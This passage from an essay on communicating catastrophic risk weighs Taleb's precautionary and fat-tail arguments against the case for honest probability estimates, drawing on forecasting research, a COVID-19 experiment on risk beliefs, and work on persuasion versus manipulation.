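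Taleb and colleagues also point out that small risks add up, so someone who keeps taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin is almost certain to be ruined eventually. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". Repetition is a good reason to judge a habit of taking risks as a whole instead of one risk at a time. But ruin isn't inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 this year and halves every year, the total will never exceed 2 in 10,000.

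Treating the loss as infinite causes a more serious problem, because avoiding one risk of ruin can increase another. Suppose a new vaccine laboratory would reduce the chance of extinction from natural pandemics by 1 in 10,000, but add a 1 in a million chance of extinction through an accident. If extinction is infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite with or without the laboratory, so we can't decide whether to build it by comparing expected losses. The sensible rule is to choose the option with the lower total chance of ruin, which requires comparing probabilities.

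The argument from fat tails is stronger. A quantity has fat tails if extreme cases can dominate the total. Wealth does, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Suppose that, at every scale, pandemics that kill ten times as many people are only a third as likely. The larger pandemics would then account for more than three times as many expected deaths as the smaller ones, so most expected deaths would come from enormous pandemics that have never happened.

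Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, report that deaths in past pandemics follow a fat-tailed distribution, which makes the average death toll a very poor guide to future pandemics. They say that even for a quantity with somewhat thinner tails, an average would need 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations of a quantity without fat tails, such as people's heights.

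We therefore learn little about someone's view of a fat-tailed danger from a single probability. Two people might both give a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills at least a million people. If one thinks each tenfold increase in deaths makes a pandemic three times as rare, she should give about 0.4% for one that kills at least a billion. If the other thinks each tenfold increase makes it thirty times as rare, he should give about 0.0004%. Researchers who ask only about a million deaths would miss this thousandfold disagreement. They should still ask for probabilities, but for several sizes of disaster.

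Taleb and colleagues also argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, just as doubts about a pilot's skill are a reason to get off the plane. They are right about things that grow exponentially. Suppose 100 people have a new infection. If cases grow by 20% a day, there will be about 24,000 after 30 days. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, it still averages 20%, but the average number of cases is about 132,000. Not knowing the growth rate makes the expected harm more than five times as large. An adviser can explain this without claiming that the rate is 30%.

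### Can better forecasts and more caution go together?

Taleb and his co-authors also attacked forecasting tournaments, calling "superforecasting" a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that forecasting and precaution are separate jobs. Forecasters try to tell real threats from false ones, and policymakers decide how readily to sound the alarm. The paper illustrates this with hypothetical figures, based on earlier tournaments, for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters:

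| Real threats that trigger an alarm | False threats that trigger one, superforecasters | False threats that trigger one, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

A policymaker who becomes more cautious moves down the table, catching more real threats but also accepting more false alarms. She needs better forecasts to move from the right-hand column to the middle one.

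The figures also partly support Taleb, because better forecasting helps least when policymakers are most cautious. If policymakers want to catch half of the real threats, superforecasters cut the rate of false alarms roughly in half. If they want to catch 99%, superforecasters reduce it only from 96% to 90%. These figures come from questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their training to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but nobody knows how quickly.

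There is a good argument that precaution depends on probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors want to exclude "frivolous risk claims", but they can't do this without judging how plausible each claim is. If they excluded none, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop a new technology, such as a crop or a particle accelerator. Preparing for disasters is also expensive, so governments have to decide which ones to prepare for first.

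Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. In the stockpile example, a rise of that size would justify the spare hospitals too. But an adviser who had always said 10% to encourage caution would have had no way to tell the president that the danger had grown.

### Fear that ignores probability

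Sunstein (2002) warns in *Probability Neglect* that when frightened people neglect probability, governments may spend a lot of money for little benefit. Such spending may even be illegal in the United States, where some laws let an agency regulate a danger only if it can show that the risk is significant or that the benefits exceed the costs.

Fear can also lead people into greater danger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that tighter airport security may increase deaths if people drive instead of flying, because driving is much riskier. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think such precautions almost certainly increased the overall risk of death.

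These examples are convincing because we know how often people die in car crashes. Nobody could show as clearly that a precaution against nuclear war or human extinction had done more harm than good. Sunstein also says that neglecting probability can lead people to underreact, because they may treat a real danger as if it didn't exist.

Sunstein makes an exception for cases where people can't assign any probabilities. He thinks they might then do well to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which puts him closer to Taleb than he first appears. But this rule can't help when every option has the same worst case. If humanity could go extinct with or without the vaccine laboratory, the rule gives no reason for or against building it. The exception also rarely applies, because people can usually say whether one danger is more likely than another.

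### The case for exaggerating, and the case against

Some people might accept all this and still favour exaggeration, because accurate numbers often lead to too little action. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are much less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently, though the danger may be the same. Individuals also have little reason to prepare for disasters when most of the benefit goes to others. If people do half as much as they should when they hear the true figure, a higher figure might lead them to do the right amount.

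Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) defends people whom psychologists call paranoid for overestimating small risks. It argues that our ancestors wouldn't have survived if they had tolerated risks to the whole group. This may be true, but it only supports acting on low probabilities, because our ancestors could have avoided a risk without overestimating its probability.

Exaggeration also works only while people believe it. Suppose the public learns that officials multiply every risk by ten, and starts dividing their figures by ten. The next time officials give an honest estimate of 1%, people will take it to mean 0.1%, which is too low to justify even the stockpile. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) warns that persuasion disguised as information can backfire badly when people find out.

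During a 1976 referendum campaign in California, a federal energy agency handed out 78,000 pamphlets defending the safety of nuclear power. A congressional watchdog criticised the agency, members of Congress were outraged, and the agency lost credibility. The pamphlets were meant to reassure people, but officials who exaggerated a danger could lose trust in the same way.

Exaggerating one danger also takes attention away from others. If a charity makes a catastrophe look ten times as likely as it is, donors may give the charity money that would have done five times as much good for another cause. If every charity exaggerates by the same factor, the ranking of causes won't change, but donors will still think too many of them are urgent.

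### When people learn that they are safer than they thought

COVID-19 let researchers study what happens when people stop overestimating a danger. In March 2020, Abel, Byker and Carpenter asked 928 Americans how many of every 1,000 infected people in different age groups would die (*Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, 2020). Most participants were middle-aged or younger. On average, they overestimated the risk to young people about tenfold, but they tended to underestimate the risk to old people. Their median estimates for people over 70 were less than half the published rates.

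The researchers then told some participants the published death rate for their own age group, such as 2 in 1,000 for people under 40. Others learned both that rate and the rate for older people, such as 148 in 1,000 for those over 80. A control group learned neither. Everyone could then watch two public health videos, one about protecting themselves and one about protecting older people. The researchers recorded who finished each video without telling the participants.

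About 45% of each group finished the video about protecting themselves. Among people who had learned only their own risk, about 23% finished the other video, compared with about 32% of the control group. People who had also learned the risk to the old finished it at the same rate as the control group.

People may have become less helpful because correcting one of their beliefs made another less accurate. In a follow-up experiment with 193 people, those who learned only the rate for their own age group lowered their median estimate for the elderly, which was already too low. Abel and colleagues suggest that this may explain why fewer people watched the video. People seem to assume that risk rises steadily with age, but it rises exponentially. Telling them the risk to the elderly, without exaggerating it, restored their interest in protecting the elderly.

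The follow-up also shows that estimates are hard to correct. People who read that the death rate for those under 40 was 0.2% still put it at just under 2%, compared with 4% among people who gave their estimates first. Few doubted the information, but 43% said the figures were about what they had expected, even though many of their estimates had been far too high. Abel and his co-authors suspect that many people think of both 0.2% and 2% as "low".

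People who felt dread when they read the information were more likely to watch the videos and to donate to a public health fund. This is probably the best evidence in the study for using alarm, but it is only a correlation. People who already cared more about the pandemic may have been more likely both to feel dread and to help.

Finishing a video of about two and a half minutes is also weak evidence of how people would behave around an elderly neighbour. When the researchers asked about other behaviour, learning the risk to old people didn't make participants more willing to wear a mask, and it made them less willing to cancel a dinner party.

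If accurate beliefs lead people to take fewer precautions, whether that counts as success depends on whom the precautions protect. A 25-year-old who learns that her risk of dying is 2 in 1,000 rather than 15 in 1,000 can reasonably take fewer precautions for her own sake. If the same fact makes her careless around her grandmother, she also needs to know her grandmother's risk. If she knows both risks and still does little, her beliefs about risk aren't the problem. Someone could try to convince her that she owes more to other people, or the government could make a rule, but a false number would only add a mistaken belief.

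Comparing personal risks can hide the danger to others. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues compared the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 with the risk of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles a day. Taleb and colleagues replied that car accidents aren't contagious. Even if the comparison was accurate for one person, it was a poor guide to how much a country should do to stop the virus.

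### Informing and persuading

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff distinguishes persuasive communication, which tries to lead people to a particular belief or action, from non-persuasive communication, which gives them what they need to make their own choices. In the interview *Baruch Fischhoff* (2020), he recalls that companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology asked him and his colleagues in the 1970s to help make the public understand that their technologies had great benefits and low risks. A campaigner who wants help making the public more afraid is also asking for persuasive communication.

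*‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* defines persuasion as giving people selected reasons to produce a particular result, and calls it manipulative to the extent that it works by causing mistakes. A lecturer who describes every false nuclear alarm and none of the safeguards is persuading her audience, even if everything she says is true. If she puts the risk at 10% when she believes it is 1%, she is manipulating them, because the lecture works only if they believe something she thinks is false.

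*Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* suggests that persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is greater and when people's behaviour affects others more. It is harder to justify when nobody is sure the recommended behaviour does more good than harm. For catastrophes, these considerations often conflict. A nuclear war would affect almost everyone, but people disagree about whether disarmament makes one less likely. A lecturer might therefore be justified in urging people to take the danger seriously, but not in pressing them to support a particular policy.

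The National Research Council agreed that officials may always inform people and may never deceive them, but found no clear rule for cases in between. It thought attempts to influence the public need approval through a legitimate political process, especially when they come close to deception or limit people's freedom. The warnings on American cigarette packets met this standard because Congress had debated and approved them.

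The council's Committee on Risk Perception and Communication, which wrote the book, considered risk communication successful if it gives people more accurate information for their decisions and leaves them satisfied that they are adequately informed, within the limits of available knowledge. The committee included satisfaction because people who distrust a source will reject even accurate information from it.

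Neither criterion requires people to change their behaviour. A fully informed person may still choose to smoke or go skydiving, so the council considered behaviour change the wrong test of whether someone has made an informed choice. By this standard, a frightening lecture could fail even if it brought in many donations.

The council also said that a decision-maker knows enough when no other available information would justify a different choice. A very rough probability may therefore be sufficient. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. Someone considering a safety measure that is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1% can support it without deciding which group is right. If the measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 1%, the two estimates lead to different choices, and the person has to decide which group to trust.
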